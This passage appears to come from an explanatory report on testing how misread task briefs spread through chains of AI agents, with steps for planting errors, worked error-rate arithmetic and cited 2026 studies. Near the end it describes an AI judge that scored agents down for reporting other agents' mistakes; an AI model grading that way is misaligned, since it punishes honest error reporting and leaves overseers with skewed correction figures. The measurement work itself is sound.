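3. Run the same jobs again with a known misreading planted in one brief, such as "proof means a warehouse scan", and record whether each later agent corrects it.
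4. Give every brief to two separate copies of the receiving agent and count how often both get it wrong.
5. Repeat the planted misreadings with the checker in place, first alone and then as part of the full team.

Planting errors is necessary because ordinary runs contain too few faulty briefs to show how often agents correct them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) plants false facts in chains of up to seven agents and tracks which ones later agents correct, weaken or amplify. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run each task with and without a planted error and compare what every agent receives and passes on. If the error changes an agent's input by 0.4 on their scale and its output by 0.2, the agent has halved the effect. They combined these measurements along the chain to predict which set-ups were most vulnerable. The predictions were fairly good, with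 a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the individual agents. Their tasks were factual questions, so the method still needs testing on goals.

Suppose the shop tests 600 sound briefs and 36 become faulty, which puts *q* at 6%, give or take 2 points. Of 200 planted misreadings, the next agent corrects 50, so *c* is 25%, give or take 6 points. The share of faulty briefs will then settle at 0.06/0.31, or about 19%. If a chain starts with a correct brief, the brief should be faulty 6% of the time after one hand-off, 10% after two and 13% after three. If the owner finds 25% after three, something in the chain is making errors more common than the separate measurements suggest, and diffusion of responsibility is a plausible cause.

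The owner can use the same numbers to choose a remedy. If clearer briefs halved the new errors, the long-run figure would fall from 19% to 11%. If a check against the courier's and post office's records raised the correction rate to 75%, it would fall to 7%.

If the two copies in step 4 made independent errors, they would misread about 2 of the same briefs out of 600. If they misread the same 20, they share more than half of the 36 misreadings, and a second reader on the same model will miss those. The owner should then rewrite those 20 briefs or try a checker built on a different model.

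The owner can also test whether the formula fits by plotting the error after each round against the error before it, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If the points lie close to a straight line, its slope is 1 − γ and its height at zero is ν. A curve that passes through zero and starts out nearly flat would be much better, because small errors would then shrink faster at each layer, as they do in a code below its threshold.

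Someone should read a sample of the records instead of relying on automated labels. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that marked agents down for reporting other agents' mistakes. At the shop, a judge like that would count a subagent's warning about a bad brief as another error, and the measured correction rate would be too low. Like Wang and colleagues, that person can note for each failure where the error entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it and whether any agent responded.

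The owner has to repeat the measurements after changing the model, even if the new one is better. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.
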